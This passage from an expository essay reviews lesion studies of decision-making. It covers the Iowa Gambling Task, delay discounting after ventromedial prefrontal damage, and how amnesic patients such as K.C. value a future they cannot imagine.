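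Most students knew which decks were best from the first round of questions onward, and their answers showed this more reliably than their choices did. Almost everyone who chose well could give figures that justified it. Of the two clear exceptions, one seemed to be playing at random, and the other had the right idea about the decks but gave poor figures. A second group of 20 students answered the vaguer questions from the original Iowa study, and their results resembled those of the Iowa group. The vagueness of those questions probably explains why the earlier players had seemed to know so little.

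This undermines the claim that unconscious signals guide healthy players before they know anything. Players may instead sweat before taking a card from deck B because they know it is a bad deck. Bechara and colleagues replied that these anticipatory responses had begun when players had only minimal knowledge. Maia and McClelland (2005) then checked when their own students had realised that the $50 decks were the good ones. On every measure, at least 80 percent knew by the 50th card. Maia and McClelland found no statistically significant evidence in the Iowa data of stronger responses to the bad decks before that point.

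The skin conductance responses may not track how bad a deck is. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable results. Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks were more variable, and players then responded more strongly before choosing from the good decks, which they still preferred. The Iowa group replied that these responses could be positive markers. They may be, but skin conductance rises with both positive and negative arousal, so the player would need some other signal to know whether to approach or avoid the deck. The review *What have we learned about the processes involved in the Iowa Gambling Task from developmental studies?* cites later experiments that also found stronger responses before bad decks in healthy people. These experiments strengthen the basic observation but don't show what the responses are for.

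Maia and McClelland tested only healthy students, and they accept that some patients can correctly say which decks are bad. The Iowa group objected that if knowledge produces the anticipatory responses, these patients should have had them, but they had none. Maia and McClelland replied that the injury could have cut both the route from knowledge to the sweat glands and the route from knowledge to choice. The ventromedial cortex sends signals to the brainstem and hypothalamus, which control bodily reactions, and separately to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions. A lesion there usually covers several distinct areas, so it could easily damage both routes. The lack of sweating would then be a second symptom of the injury rather than the cause of the bad choices.

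Maia and McClelland's finding makes the patients look a little less unusual, because healthy students also chose decks they knew were worse. They attribute this to exploration, since a player who is unsure about a deck has good reason to try it again. Exploration could also explain some of the patients' bad choices, but it is a poor explanation for EVR, who was still losing the fourth time he played.

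### A game without any delay

Maia and McClelland also object that no loss in the game comes later than the choice that causes it. Players take the penalty for a card when they turn it, and taking a card from deck A now doesn't make a future card from deck C any worse. This objection matters more for the question of foresight, because the Iowa group described the patients as preferring an immediate reward to a later loss.

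A myopic agent could therefore do well at the Iowa Gambling Task. If it cared only about the next card and had learned the averages, it would choose C or D, which gain an average of $25 per card, over A or B, which lose an average of $25. A player who keeps choosing A and B has some problem other than difficulty waiting.

One possible explanation is a greater tolerance for risk. About nine cards in ten from deck B bring $100 and no penalty, so a player who thinks only of the most likely result will favour it. Fellows reports that ventromedial patients are less averse to risk than healthy people in several gambling experiments. Many healthy people would take a certain $10 over a one-in-four chance of $100, although the gamble is worth $25 on average. In some experiments the patients made more money because they accepted bets of this kind. Lower aversion to risk would make decks A and B deter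 players less, but it wouldn't explain why anybody prefers a deck that they know loses money.

### Failing to give up an early favourite

Difficulty with learning is a better candidate explanation. Decks A and B, the $100 decks, start well. According to Maia and McClelland, deck B gives nine straight wins of $100 before its first penalty of $1,250. A good player has to learn to prefer these decks and then learn to avoid them. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and ventromedial patients often find it hard.

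Rolls and colleagues had shown this in 1994 with a much simpler game. Two patterns appeared one at a time on a touch screen. Touching one won a point and touching the other lost one. Once the patients had learned this, the experimenters swapped the rules. Patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes could report that the rules had changed, but they didn't change their behaviour. Their lesions extended further to the side than those of typical ventromedial patients, so the Iowa group doubted that the result applied to its own cases. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later found that people whose damage was confined to the ventromedial region also learned the original rules normally but adapted poorly when the rules were reversed.

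Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, then tested whether this explained the card game. They reshuffled the decks so that A and B no longer looked good at the start, changing nothing else. With the reshuffled decks, the ventromedial patients played about as well as healthy people.

This result is the strongest evidence against the idea that the patients are indifferent to the future. The reshuffled game has the same long-run losses as the original, so anyone who did not care about them should have done badly in both. The result is also a problem for the somatic marker hypothesis, because a patient without markers should struggle whatever the order of the cards. The groups in such studies are small, so researchers may have missed a real difference. But the patients' trouble with the original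 game is usually easy to detect even in small groups, so failing to find it in the reshuffled game is still informative.

In reply, Bechara and colleagues of the Iowa group argue that a person needs a stop signal to reverse a preference, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They add that some ventromedial patients do well on simple reversal tasks but still fail the card game, and that many, including EVR, do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule also changes. Maia and McClelland respond that the sorting test requires people to shift attention, for example from colour to shape, which depends on the lateral prefrontal cortex. They also point out that damage to the parts of the striatum that receive ventromedial signals impairs reversal too, which suggests that the brain can reverse a preference directly, without relying on signals from the body.

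The Iowa group's best reply is that the patients don't just stick to one deck. After a large loss they avoid the deck for a while, as healthy people do, but they return to it sooner. Bechara and colleagues cite an analysis by Stout, who fitted a mathematical model to the patients' choices and found that the most recent result guided them more than the whole record did. This counts against the idea that the patients are simply unable to give up a deck they used to prefer. But it doesn't support the idea that they are indifferent to the future either, because a player who judges a deck by its last card or two has a poor estimate of what the next card will bring, which is a fault in modelling.

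### Knowledge that does not reach the choice

The evidence that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex matters for the task is fairly strong. Glascher et al. (2012) mapped the lesions of 344 patients and linked poor performance to damage in the lower and front parts of the prefrontal cortex, including the ventromedial region. But Fellows and Farah found that patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up and to the side, also did badly, and difficulty with reversal did not explain their results. The Iowa group accepts this finding and attributes it to poor working memory. A low score therefore doesn't show by itself what has gone wrong, which weakens studies that use the score to measure concern for the future.

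Some patients say one thing and choose another, and this finding has held up better against criticism than the explanations of it. It appeared in both the Iowa game and the touch-screen game, and Maia and McClelland, the hypothesis's sharpest critics here, call it fascinating and still unexplained. It may also matter outside the laboratory, since patients who do worse at reversal tend to have more trouble in daily life. A man who knows that his business partner has become unreliable but keeps working with him because the first year went well would be making much the same mistake.

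One reading is that the brain learns the value of an option in at least two ways. A patient could learn in words that deck B loses money, while a slower or more forgetful kind of learning, which has more influence on the choice, still gives the deck a high value. These would be conflicting predictions about deck B. The patient's stated forecast would have lost its influence on the choice, but an inaccurate forecast would still be driving it, so the patient would not be predicting a loss and not minding it. If a patient named deck C when asked which deck to keep for the rest of the game, and then chose deck B, that would at least show that the verbal forecast included a preference.

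Damasio may be right that these patients forecast accurately but the forecast carries no feeling. That would explain their missing anticipatory responses, but a cut in the pathway that produces those responses would explain them equally well. Neither version of the card game can show whether the patients give less weight to distant outcomes, because players never have to wait for an outcome. Offering them a choice between a sum of money today and a larger sum next month would test this more directly.

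## How ventromedial patients discount and imagine the future

Fellows and Farah, who also reshuffled the Iowa decks, tested more directly whether ventromedial damage makes people care less about the future in *Dissociable elements of human foresight* (2005). They compared 12 people with ventromedial damage, 13 with dorsolateral frontal damage, 13 with damage outside the frontal lobes and 26 healthy people. Each person made 27 choices between a hypothetical sum now and a larger one 7 to 180 days later. If ventromedial damage does make people care less about the future, those patients should have had the largest discount rates.

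| Group | Mean discount rate (k, per day) | Value now of $100 in 180 days | Most distant event named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 0.017 | $25 | 5.6 years |
| Dorsolateral damage | 0.012 | $32 | 9.4 years |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | 0.019 | $23 | 10.0 years |
| Healthy | 0.012 | $32 | 13.0 years |

Discount rates did not differ significantly between the groups, and the people with intact frontal lobes had the highest average rate. The ventromedial patients also seemed to understand the task, since on average fewer than two of their 27 choices were inconsistent with the others.

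Discount rates varied widely within every group, so an experiment with 12 ventromedial patients could have missed a moderate difference. Fellows and Farah reply that the same task is sensitive enough to detect steeper discounting in cigarette smokers and heroin users. However, the ventromedial patient with the most extensive damage discounted more steeply than any other participant.

### A shorter view of one's own life

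The last column of the table comes from a different task. The experimenter asked people to think of five events that might happen to them in the rest of their lives, and then to estimate how far off each one was. The most distant event gave the person's time horizon, or how far ahead they looked when nobody specified a date. All the groups named similar kinds of events, such as weddings, new houses, illness and winning the lottery, but the ventromedial patients' events were closer to the present.

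Brain damage of any kind may shorten the horizon a little, since the non-frontal patients also looked less far ahead than healthy people. The ventromedial patients' horizon was significantly shorter still, but the evidence isn't strong. Individual answers varied greatly, and the researchers used a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach by testing for a difference only in the predicted direction. Even on that test, the comparison between ventromedial and dorsolateral patients narrowly missed significance.

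Taken at face value, the two results almost reverse the usual account of ventromedial patients. The patients gave later money a normal weight when offered it on a stated date, but when they chose the date themselves, they didn't look as far ahead as other people. Such a patient might turn down $40 today for $70 in June, yet never think about June unless someone mentions it. EVR's test results left the same possibility open, because he could describe consequences when a psychologist asked but may not have considered them unprompted.

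Fellows and Farah also gave some of the participants questionnaires about apathy and impulsiveness. People with higher apathy scores had shorter horizons (a rank correlation of −0.59), but apathy was unrelated to the discount rate. Impulsiveness was unrelated to the horizon. The apathy scores came from only 24 people, 14 of them healthy. The four dorsolateral patients among them were as apathetic as the six ventromedial patients, but the dorsolateral group's horizon was close to that of the non-frontal patients. So apathy alone probably doesn't explain the ventromedial patients' short horizon.

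The link with apathy also makes the horizon harder to interpret, because someone with little motivation makes few long-range plans and so has fewer distant events to mention. The task may therefore measure how much people want from the future as well as how far ahead they can imagine.

### Steep discounting after orbitofrontal damage

Most later experiments have found that ventromedial patients do discount more steeply. In *The neurobiology of intertemporal choice*, Sellitto, Ciaramelli and di Pellegrino (2011) review their 2010 experiment, which compared seven ventromedial patients with healthy people and with patients whose damage was outside the frontal lobes. The rewards were money, snacks and discount vouchers. €40 in a month was worth about €32 now to healthy people, but only about €12 to the ventromedial patients. The non-frontal patients discounted normally, which suggests that brain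 damage in general was not the cause. A smaller follow-up with real money gave the same result.

Like everyone else, the patients waited more readily for money than for food, so they were not simply taking whatever they could have at once. They also did not describe themselves as especially impulsive, although people with ventromedial damage often lack insight into how they have changed.

Sellitto and colleagues think that the location of the damage explains why Fellows and Farah found no effect. The damage in their own patients centred on the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the ventromedial region on the underside of the frontal lobes. Some of Fellows and Farah's patients had damage higher up, on the inner surface of the lobes, and an intact orbitofrontal cortex. In the 2010 experiment, patients with more damage to one orbitofrontal area (Brodmann area 11) discounted more steeply.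 Animal experiments also support this explanation. The explanation is plausible, but a correlation across seven people is weak support for it, and nobody has reanalysed Fellows and Farah's patients by whether their damage reached the orbitofrontal cortex.

Peters and D'Esposito (2016), in *Effects of Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex Lesions on Self-Control in Intertemporal Choice*, also found that nine patients with orbitofrontal damage were more impatient than 19 healthy people. The damage also disrupted how patients rated rewards when they weren't choosing between them. This suggests that the patients had trouble judging what a reward was worth to them, in addition to any trouble resisting temptation.

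The patients' impatience depended on whether the earlier reward was available immediately or both rewards lay in the future. Everybody was more patient when both were delayed, but the difference was larger in the patients. Peters and D'Esposito (2020), in *The drift diffusion model as the choice rule*, confirmed this by reanalysing the same people's choices together with their response times. In their model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold, and gathers it faster when the options differ more in value. In both groups, this model described more than 98 percent of trials better than one that ignored value. So the patients were still choosing according to value, but immediate rewards attracted them unusually strongly. This is a narrower fault than indifference to the future, because a person who didn't care about later outcomes would have no reason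 to become so much more patient when both rewards were delayed.

There is some evidence against another possible explanation, that patients take the early money because they doubt the later money will arrive. In *Does ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage really increase impulsiveness*, Mok, Green and colleagues found that their eight ventromedial patients discounted delayed rewards more steeply than healthy people but uncertain rewards less steeply. People who readily accept long odds are unlikely to turn down a later payment just because it might fall through. The patients could still believe that the odds of payment are very low, but nothing in the results suggests it.

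The largest lesion study, *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* (Su, Garvert and colleagues, 2025), tested 33 people with medial prefrontal damage, 17 with damage elsewhere and 71 healthy people. The participants believed they would receive one of their choices as a bonus. The medial prefrontal patients discounted more steeply than healthy people, but so did the patients with damage elsewhere, and the two patient groups did not differ. If this is right, some of the steep discounting in other experiments may result from brain injury in general. Experiments that compare ventromedial patients only with healthy people can't rule this out.

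Su and colleagues then searched within the medial prefrontal group for places where damage was associated with impatience. They found none at their planned threshold. In a looser, exploratory search, they found a few tiny clusters in the lower parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum. The cortical clusters were in areas 13 and 25, not in area 11, which Sellitto and colleagues had singled out.

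The largest study doesn't settle the matter, because small, scattered lesions may not have the same effects as one that destroys most of the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides. The medial prefrontal lesions in that study had an average volume of about 2.3 cubic centimetres, a tenth of the average in Fellows and Farah's ventromedial group, and some were in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex.

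Studies of dementia give some further support. *Mapping the brain atrophy mediating increased impatience for reward in frontotemporal dementia* cites a few earlier studies suggesting that people with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia discount more steeply than healthy people. But the disease damages far more than the ventromedial region, so these studies provide little evidence about which damaged area is responsible.

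On balance, large orbitofrontal lesions probably make people discount the future more steeply. But even the patients who valued €40 in a month at €12 gave the later money some weight, so they were not myopic agents.

### Imagining events in little detail

Steep discounting would be good evidence that concern for the future and foresight are separable if the patients' foresight were normal. Sellitto and colleagues offer two explanations for the patients' impatience. The damage may interfere with valuing a later reward, which assumes that foresight is normal, or it may prevent patients from imagining the reward vividly enough to prefer it to money they could have today.

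There is good evidence that these patients imagine the future poorly. Ciaramelli and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with ventromedial damage described future events in less detail than healthy people did (Bertossi and colleagues, 2016 and 2017; Verfaellie and colleagues, 2019). Ciaramelli's team also had results for ten of their own 12 patients, who on average showed the same problem. The experimenter gave each person a cue word and asked them to describe an event from their past or future. The researchers counted internal details, which are about the event itself (who was there, what the room looked like), separately from external details, such as general facts and comments.

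When imagining future events, the four patients tested in Italy gave an average of about 10 internal details, compared with 23 for healthy people. The six tested in Canada also averaged about 10, compared with 28. The patients were just as far behind when describing the past, so the problem isn't specific to the future. The number of external details did not differ significantly, though the Canadian patients gave noticeably fewer. One patient imagined future events about as well as healthy people.

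The patients' descriptions also differ from those of people with hippocampal damage. Hippocampal patients mainly leave out where things are in relation to each other. Ventromedial patients leave that out too, along with much of what the event contains and what it would look or sound like. According to a proposal that Ciaramelli and colleagues adopt, the ventromedial cortex starts the process by retrieving general knowledge about oneself and about how such events usually go, and the hippocampus then assembles the details into a scene. On this view, a ventromedial patient who has to imagine her birthday next year struggles to begin because she doesn't recall what her birthdays are usually like.

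If the trouble is in getting started, help with starting should reduce it. In 2015, Kurczek and colleagues guided patients to pick one specific moment from a longer event before describing it. The ventromedial patients then gave as much detail as healthy people, while the hippocampal patients still did not. But a reviewer of Ciaramelli and colleagues' paper for *eLife* objected that the cue-word test also provides a prompt, and that Verfaellie's patients had received cues naming specific events and still produced few internal details. Ciaramelli and colleagues instead took Verfaellie's results to show that patients can construct events when the task requires little initiative.

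These results weaken the claim that ventromedial patients model the future normally but don't value it. They don't refute it, because a person can predict an outcome accurately without picturing it. EVR could pick the most likely outcome of a social situation, and a patient who describes next year's birthday in ten details may predict who will come as well as someone who gives 25. Some of the missing detail could also come from trouble telling a story, as another reviewer suggested. But most people who believe that imagination makes us willing to wait have vivid scenes in mind, which many of these patients lack.

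### Larger rewards and cues to imagine

Ciaramelli and colleagues tested both explanations in the same people by varying the reward's size and asking participants to imagine their own futures while they chose. Twelve ventromedial patients and 41 healthy people made hypothetical choices in which the later reward was sometimes small ($100, or €80 in Italy) and sometimes large ($2,000, or €1,500). The waits ranged from a week to ten years.

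Healthy people usually discount large rewards less steeply. Someone who would take $50 now over $100 in a year may well choose $2,000 in a year over $1,000 now, although the proportions are the same. The healthy group showed this effect clearly, but the patients showed no sign of it. The contrast was sharper when the researchers left out the four patients whose damage extended into the lateral prefrontal cortex. The area under the discounting curve, where a larger area means more patience, was 0.53 for large rewards and 0.39 for small ones in healthy people. In the remaining eight patients, it was 0.36 for large rewards and 0.40 for small ones.

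The patients therefore discounted more steeply than healthy people only when the reward was large. For small rewards the two groups were about equally impatient, and across both reward sizes together the difference was not significant. If the patients generally gave less weight to later outcomes, they should have discounted $100 more steeply too. They seemed to lack the extra patience that most people show when the reward is larger. Ciaramelli and colleagues suggest that the damaged valuation system fails to register how much better the large reward is, so it doesn't prompt the lateral prefrontal cortex to exert self-control.

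Earlier experiments found steep discounting with amounts close to the small reward in this one. Those experiments used waits of no more than a year, while this one used waits of up to ten years, and its healthy participants were less patient than those in the earlier experiments. The long waits may have changed how everyone approached the task, which makes the results for small rewards hard to compare.

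For the second part of the experiment, participants first found a plausible event in their own future, such as an anniversary or an outing, for each of the seven waits. The patients found this harder, so the researchers let everyone consult calendars and relatives. At least a month after the ordinary choices, participants made the same choices again while the screen showed a short label for the relevant event. Before choosing, they had to imagine the event in as much detail as they could for 10 to 15 seconds.

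These cues made the patients clearly more willing to wait, although Ciaramelli and colleagues had predicted little effect in people who imagine the future so poorly. The area under the patients' discounting curve rose by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.26 in healthy people.

The data barely support the researchers' conclusion that the cues worked normally in the patients. The patients' gain was about two-thirds as large as the healthy group's. The difference was not statistically significant, but a group of 12 is too small for that to mean much. To test whether the gains were equal, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data are under two hypotheses. It was 0.738, so the data were only about 1.4 times as likely if the cues help both groups equally as if they don't, which statisticians call anecdotal evidence. By comparison, the Bayes factor was 11.5 in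 favour of a real difference between the groups in the effect of reward size.

The patients' choices also became less consistent under the cues. The researchers counted a preference as inconsistent if a longer wait increased the value a participant placed on the reward by more than a tenth of its full amount. Without cues, the two groups had similar numbers of inconsistent preferences. With cues, the patients averaged 1.12 per curve and healthy people 0.61. Each curve allows only six comparisons between neighbouring waits, so about 19% of the patients' comparisons were inconsistent, which the same *eLife* reviewer considered a lot. A patient might have valued money in three years above money in one year because the three-year cue was a grandchild's wedding and the one-year cue was a dental appointment. The researchers similarly propose that the patients had trouble combining what they imagined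 with the amount and the delay.

It remains unclear how the cues helped. Ciaramelli and colleagues think the personal labels started the scene for the patients, whose intact hippocampus could then build it. They call this speculative because they didn't record what anyone imagined or for how long, and some patients seemed to spend less time imagining than healthy people. The cues might instead have drawn attention to the future or made it seem more pleasant, since the researchers had encouraged people to choose happy events. The researchers reject this because the same kind of cue doesn't reliably help people with amnesia. Every participant also made the uncued choices first, so practice could explain some of the change.

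Whichever explanation is right, the same patients gave later money more weight after a few seconds of prompting, though their brain damage and the amounts on offer had not changed. At least some of their ordinary impatience therefore probably comes from what they don't bring to mind. The short time horizons that Fellows and Farah found fit that idea well, but the missing effect of reward size does not, because the amounts were on the screen throughout.

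### Choosing and predicting for other people

Choices made for someone else can also help separate the two explanations. A patient who can't work out what waiting is worth should choose badly for other people too. In the conference poster *Examining self-other intertemporal choices in individuals with ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions*, Yalda, Halilova and colleagues (2026) asked six ventromedial patients to choose for themselves, someone close to them and an average stranger. The patients discounted more steeply than healthy people when the money was for themselves, but the researchers found no difference between the groups when it was for someone else.

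Finding no difference in six patients is weak evidence. An older experiment by Goel and colleagues, which Fellows and Farah cite, did find one. When planning the finances of an invented family, people with frontal damage concentrated on shorter-term goals than healthy people did. But not all of those patients had ventromedial damage, and drawing up a plan takes more initiative than choosing between two sums of money.

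Su and colleagues found that patients with medial prefrontal damage can learn how other people weigh the future. Participants predicted the choices of two strangers, one more patient than themselves and one less. The patients with medial prefrontal damage were right about 80 percent of the time, only slightly less often than healthy people. Afterwards, their own preferences moved further towards the impatient stranger's than healthy people's did. The researchers traced this larger shift to damage in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex, so it may not apply to a typical ventromedial patient.

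If Yalda and colleagues' result holds up, the patients understand what waiting would bring and can give it normal weight when somebody else will receive the money. Ciaramelli and colleagues cite evidence that ventromedial patients also have more trouble imagining their own future than other people's. The patients may therefore be impatient when the money is for them because they have trouble picturing their own future, rather than because they care less about it.

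## People with amnesia who value a future they cannot imagine

If ventromedial patients are impatient because they picture their future poorly, then people who can't picture it at all should be at least as impatient. K.C. lost almost all ability to picture his future in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30. *Memory as Social Glue* describes near-complete loss of his hippocampus on both sides and damage to several neighbouring structures. He kept his intelligence, his language and most of the facts he had learned before the accident, but he could not re-experience any event from his life.

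The psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing tomorrow. After 15 seconds, K.C. said he didn't know. When Tulving asked what his mind was like as he tried to think about it, he said, "Blank, I guess", and compared it to being in an empty room and being told to find a chair. H.M., another famous amnesic patient, gave little more detail when asked the same question in 1992. He replied "whatever is beneficial", according to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*.

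### Money now or money later

Donna Kwan, Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues tested K.C.'s delay discounting in 2012. He chose between a smaller sum immediately and either $100 or $2,000 after a wait of between a week and ten years. The researchers thought someone with no sense of the future might always take the money now, or might ignore the wait and always take the larger sum, according to YFile, the news site of York University in Toronto, where Kwan and Rosenbaum worked.

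K.C. accepted less money to get it sooner, but waited when the later sum was large enough. His discounting curves for both amounts fell well within the range of 18 healthy men. He couldn't explain why he sometimes chose to wait. When Kwan later pressed him on how he might spend the money, he said he supposed he would "put it in the bank".

In 2013 the same group reported similar results for three more people with amnesia, known as D.A., D.G. and H.C. The group also gave all four people a questionnaire about attitudes to time. K.C. scored in the lowest percentile for living for present pleasure, and his highest scores were for looking to the future and feeling positive about the past. The other three also scored low for living for the present. These answers are weaker evidence than the choices, because someone who wanted little from either the present or the future would also score low for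 present pleasure. K.C. had been a thrill-seeker, but after his accident he became placid and rarely started a conversation.

For her doctoral dissertation, *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, Kwan (2015) tested six people with amnesia more thoroughly. She gave them a cue-word test like the one Ciaramelli and colleagues used, about events in the next five years. They then made the same kinds of choices about money as K.C. had. The table gives each person's approximate percentile relative to healthy people, so 50 is typical. A higher percentile means more detail, more patience or a larger benefit from cues to imagine the future.

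| Person | Cause of amnesia | Detail in imagined future | Patience for $100 | Patience for $2,000 | Benefit from cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | head injury | below 1 | 50 | 63 | 5 |
| D.A. | encephalitis | 5 | 80 | 57 | 18 |
| D.G. | cardiac arrest | below 1 | 38 | 29 | 74 |
| L.D. | epilepsy and surgery for it | 19 | 29 | 76 | 31 |
| B.L. | electrocution and cardiac arrest | 8 | 50 | 50 | 89 |
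| S.N. | stroke | 2 | 26 | 36 | 28 |

Healthy people differ so much in how steeply they discount that one patient within their range proves little. The six patients together are more convincing. They average about the 46th percentile for $100 and the 52nd for $2,000, and none is below the 25th for either amount. A sample of six can't rule out a small effect of amnesia, but an effect as large as the one Sellitto and colleagues found after orbitofrontal damage looks very unlikely.

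Some of the six are better tests than others. L.D. imagined the future only a little less well than average, and S.N.'s main injury was to the thalamus, a structure connected to the hippocampus. K.C. and D.G. had the most trouble imagining the future, but K.C.'s injuries were so widespread that his difficulty can't be traced to any one region, and D.G. could not have an MRI scan because he had an implanted defibrillator. B.L. is useful because his hippocampal damage was mostly limited to one part, the dentate gyrus. He still imagined the future poorly and discounted normally.

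Kwan also asked the six people to choose between a certain sum and a chance of a larger one. All of them responded to the odds about as much as healthy people did, so a strong preference for risk is unlikely to explain why they were willing to wait for money that might never arrive.

K.C. also showed the Allais paradox, a common inconsistency in choices about risk. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but switch to the $4,000 gamble when both chances are divided by four, to 25 and 20 percent. One explanation is that they imagine how much they would regret giving up a sure thing and ending up with nothing. But Craver, Cova and colleagues (2014), in *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, found that K.C. made the usual choices, although he could barely imagine any future experience. He could explain what regret is and how a person might try to put things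 right, but he couldn't name anything he regretted.

### What K.C. still knew about the future

The main objection to using K.C. as an example of concern without foresight is that he had lost only one kind of foresight. He knew that the future consists of events that haven't happened yet, that he could change it by acting differently, and that nobody can undo a murder. He correctly ordered ten of 15 events from his own life, and had no knowledge of four of the other five. He also knew what money is and that a year is longer than a month, and choosing between $60 now and $100 in a year requires little more knowledge than this.

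Craver and colleagues largely agree. They object to the popular idea that people like K.C. are stuck in time, arguing that it depends on a gradual change in the meaning of "temporal consciousness". Writers first use the term for the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future, which K.C. had lost, and then slip into using it for any awareness of time. Craver and colleagues hold that the human sense of time is made up of many abilities, and that K.C. had lost a few of them.

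K.C.'s impairment, like that of other people with hippocampal damage, may not be specific to time. Kwan describes an experiment in which K.C. recognised details from well-known fairy tales and Bible stories but had trouble combining them into a rich story of his own. Others have a narrower problem. After a cardiac arrest, S.G., the subject of *Episodic future thinking and future-based decision-making in a case of retrograde amnesia* (2018), lost his memories of his entire life. He can't imagine events in his own future, but he can imagine fictitious events that don't involve him.

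K.C.'s choices are strong evidence against the theory that people must imagine later rewards to value them, since knowing facts about the future seems to have been enough for him. But that knowledge is also a form of modelling, so he is not a clear case of someone who cares about the future without modelling it.

Kwan asked her six patients informally how they had made their choices, and their answers fit this reading. D.A. said he had estimated inflation and interest rates, which he knew about from his former profession. K.C., D.G., B.L. and S.N. mentioned a gut feeling, and D.G. also said he had wondered whether he could wait that long. None of them reported picturing what they would do with the money unless Kwan prompted them. She didn't interview the healthy participants this way, so they may not picture anything either.

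Money may also be unusually easy to value without imagination. *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes* makes this criticism of discounting experiments, and gives the example of choosing between a can of beer today and a bottle of champagne in a week. A person can tell which of two sums is larger from the numbers, but may have to imagine drinking the champagne to know whether it is worth the wait. K.C.'s choices are therefore weaker evidence about decisions such as whether to move abroad for a better job, where the options have no stated values.

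Some evidence from dementia points the other way. The review *Subjective Time in Dementia* cites research on people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, in whom worse memory and worse future thinking were associated with steeper discounting. These conditions can affect much more than the hippocampus, so the steeper discounting may come from damage elsewhere. Losing the ability to imagine the future may also matter more when other abilities are failing too.

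The amnesic patients also make it harder to explain why ventromedial patients are impatient. Both groups describe their own futures in little detail, but people with amnesia discount normally, so poor imagination alone can't cause steep discounting. But the two groups imagine poorly in different ways. If ventromedial damage makes it hard to call up general knowledge about oneself, as Ciaramelli and colleagues suppose, it could weaken the knowledge that K.C. seems to have relied on. The damage could also disrupt valuation directly.

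### Do cues help people with amnesia?

Healthy people often choose more patiently after an experimenter asks them to imagine a future event. If the benefit comes from imagining the event in detail, people with amnesia shouldn't get it. Two groups of researchers tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

At the Veterans Affairs hospital in Boston, Daniela Palombo, Margaret Keane and Mieke Verfaellie asked people to imagine spending a set sum in a set way, such as $54 at a bar in a month's time. This made healthy people more patient but had no effect on people with amnesia. Kwan, Craver and colleagues, in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice* (2015), instead used events from people's own lives. The six people in the table and 20 healthy volunteers used their calendars to find these events, and S.N.'s mother supplied several of his more distant ones.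 Much as in Ciaramelli and colleagues' experiment with ventromedial patients, a reminder of the relevant event appeared on the screen during each choice. The researchers concluded that amnesia does not stop such cues from changing people's choices.

The benefits varied widely. In a 2015 letter about the conflict, *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie describe most of Kwan's patients as having become more willing to wait. Four of the six did have benefits in the average range or above. But Kwan singles out only D.G. and B.L. as clear examples, and about 95 percent of healthy people would benefit more than K.C. did.

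The size of the benefit didn't depend on how well the patients could imagine the future. K.C. and D.G. had similarly severe trouble imagining it, yet D.G. gained more than the average healthy person. Kwan suggests that the extent of the damage might explain the difference. K.C. and D.A., who gained least, had the most widespread damage around the hippocampus, while D.G. and B.L. had suffered a lack of oxygen, which can leave some of the hippocampus working. This is plausible, but the explanation was made after the fact and rests on six people, one of whom couldn't be scanned.

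The patients in Boston and Toronto were broadly similar in age, test scores and brain damage, so Palombo and colleagues suspect that the different cues explain the different results. When the cue is a granddaughter's birthday party, a grandfather with amnesia may know who she is, how old she will be and that he would like to buy her something, even if he can't picture the party. He has no such knowledge to draw on when the cue is spending $54 at a bar.

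If that's right, the cues worked through semantic knowledge and should have brought mostly general facts to mind for Kwan's patients. Nobody can check this, because the researchers didn't ask the patients to describe what came to mind. When Palombo's group asked their patients, they described specific events, but in very little detail. Among healthy people, those who gave more sensory detail became more willing to wait.

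A later experiment, by Palombo's group in 2016, also supports a semantic route. People with amnesia listed things they could buy, which doesn't require imagining a scene, and they became more patient afterwards.

Another possible explanation is that the calendar events helped some patients imagine an actual scene. Kwan's dissertation contains evidence for this: patients with mild or moderate amnesia described their futures noticeably better when she replaced the single-word prompts with specific, personal ones. This would explain why K.C., whose amnesia was the most severe, gained so little. If it is right, the patients who benefited are poor evidence that cues work without imagination.

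### Waiting for a photograph

Participants made all of these choices without waiting for the money or receiving it. In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced* (2023), Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues tested whether people with amnesia would also choose normally when they had to wait and then got the reward.

The reward was a photograph, such as a landscape or a wild animal. On each trial, people could see it immediately with thick black lines across it, or wait between 1 and 25 seconds and see all of it. They knew how much the lines would hide but not what the photograph showed. If they chose to wait, a bar slowly filled on the screen. For each delay, the computer adjusted how much the lines hid until it found the point where the person had no preference between the two options. Every five trials, it added extra waiting to make up the time,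 so that people couldn't finish sooner by choosing the partly hidden photograph.

Seven people with amnesia and 16 healthy people did this task. In another session, they chose between a hypothetical sum now and a hypothetical $100 after a delay of one day to ten years. The patients again discounted the hypothetical money normally. With the photographs, healthy people became much less willing to wait as the delay grew, while the patients became only slightly less willing. The curve crossed the halfway point between the least and most valuable picture within the 25 seconds for 13 of the 16 healthy people but only two of the seven patients.

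The usual hyperbola can't describe this result well, because it has only one adjustable number. Patt and colleagues used a more flexible curve, which can be written like this:

V = A/(1 + (D/H)ˢ)

H is the delay at which the reward has lost half its value, and s is how sensitive the person is to changes in the delay. When s is 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola with k = 1/H. If H is 10 seconds and s is 1, a picture is worth 67 percent of its full value after a 5-second wait and 33 percent after 20 seconds. If s is 0.3 instead, it is worth 55 percent after 5 seconds and 45 percent after 20, so quadrupling the wait makes little difference. The patients' curves for photographs were similarly flat, with an estimated s about a third of the healthy group's.

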